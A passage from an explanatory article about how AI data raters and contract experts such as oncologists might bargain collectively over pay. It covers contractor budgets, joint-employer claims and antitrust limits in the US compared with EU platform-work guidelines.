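Raters also have to bargain with a company that depends on Google's budget. A raise of $2 an hour for 1,800 full-time raters would cost about $7.2 million a year, a trivial amount for Google but perhaps a large part of GlobalLogic's profit on the contract. Google has distanced itself from the dispute. Fortune's *Union accuses Google of retaliating against workers for organizing* (2023) describes an earlier case involving 118 people who worked for another contractor, Accenture. More than 70% of them had just learned that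 they would lose their jobs. The union asked the labor board to treat Google's parent company as their joint employer, which would have brought the company that controlled the budget into the negotiations.

Contract experts could be harder to replace than raters. If 50 oncologists refused to write tasks that a lab was waiting for, the lab might settle quickly. But if the oncologists are legally independent businesses, a joint demand for higher rates can count as price-fixing. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines, however, allow many self-employed people who work through platforms to bargain together. So an oncologist in Milan might be able to join a pay campaign that would expose an oncologist in Ohio to a lawsuit.
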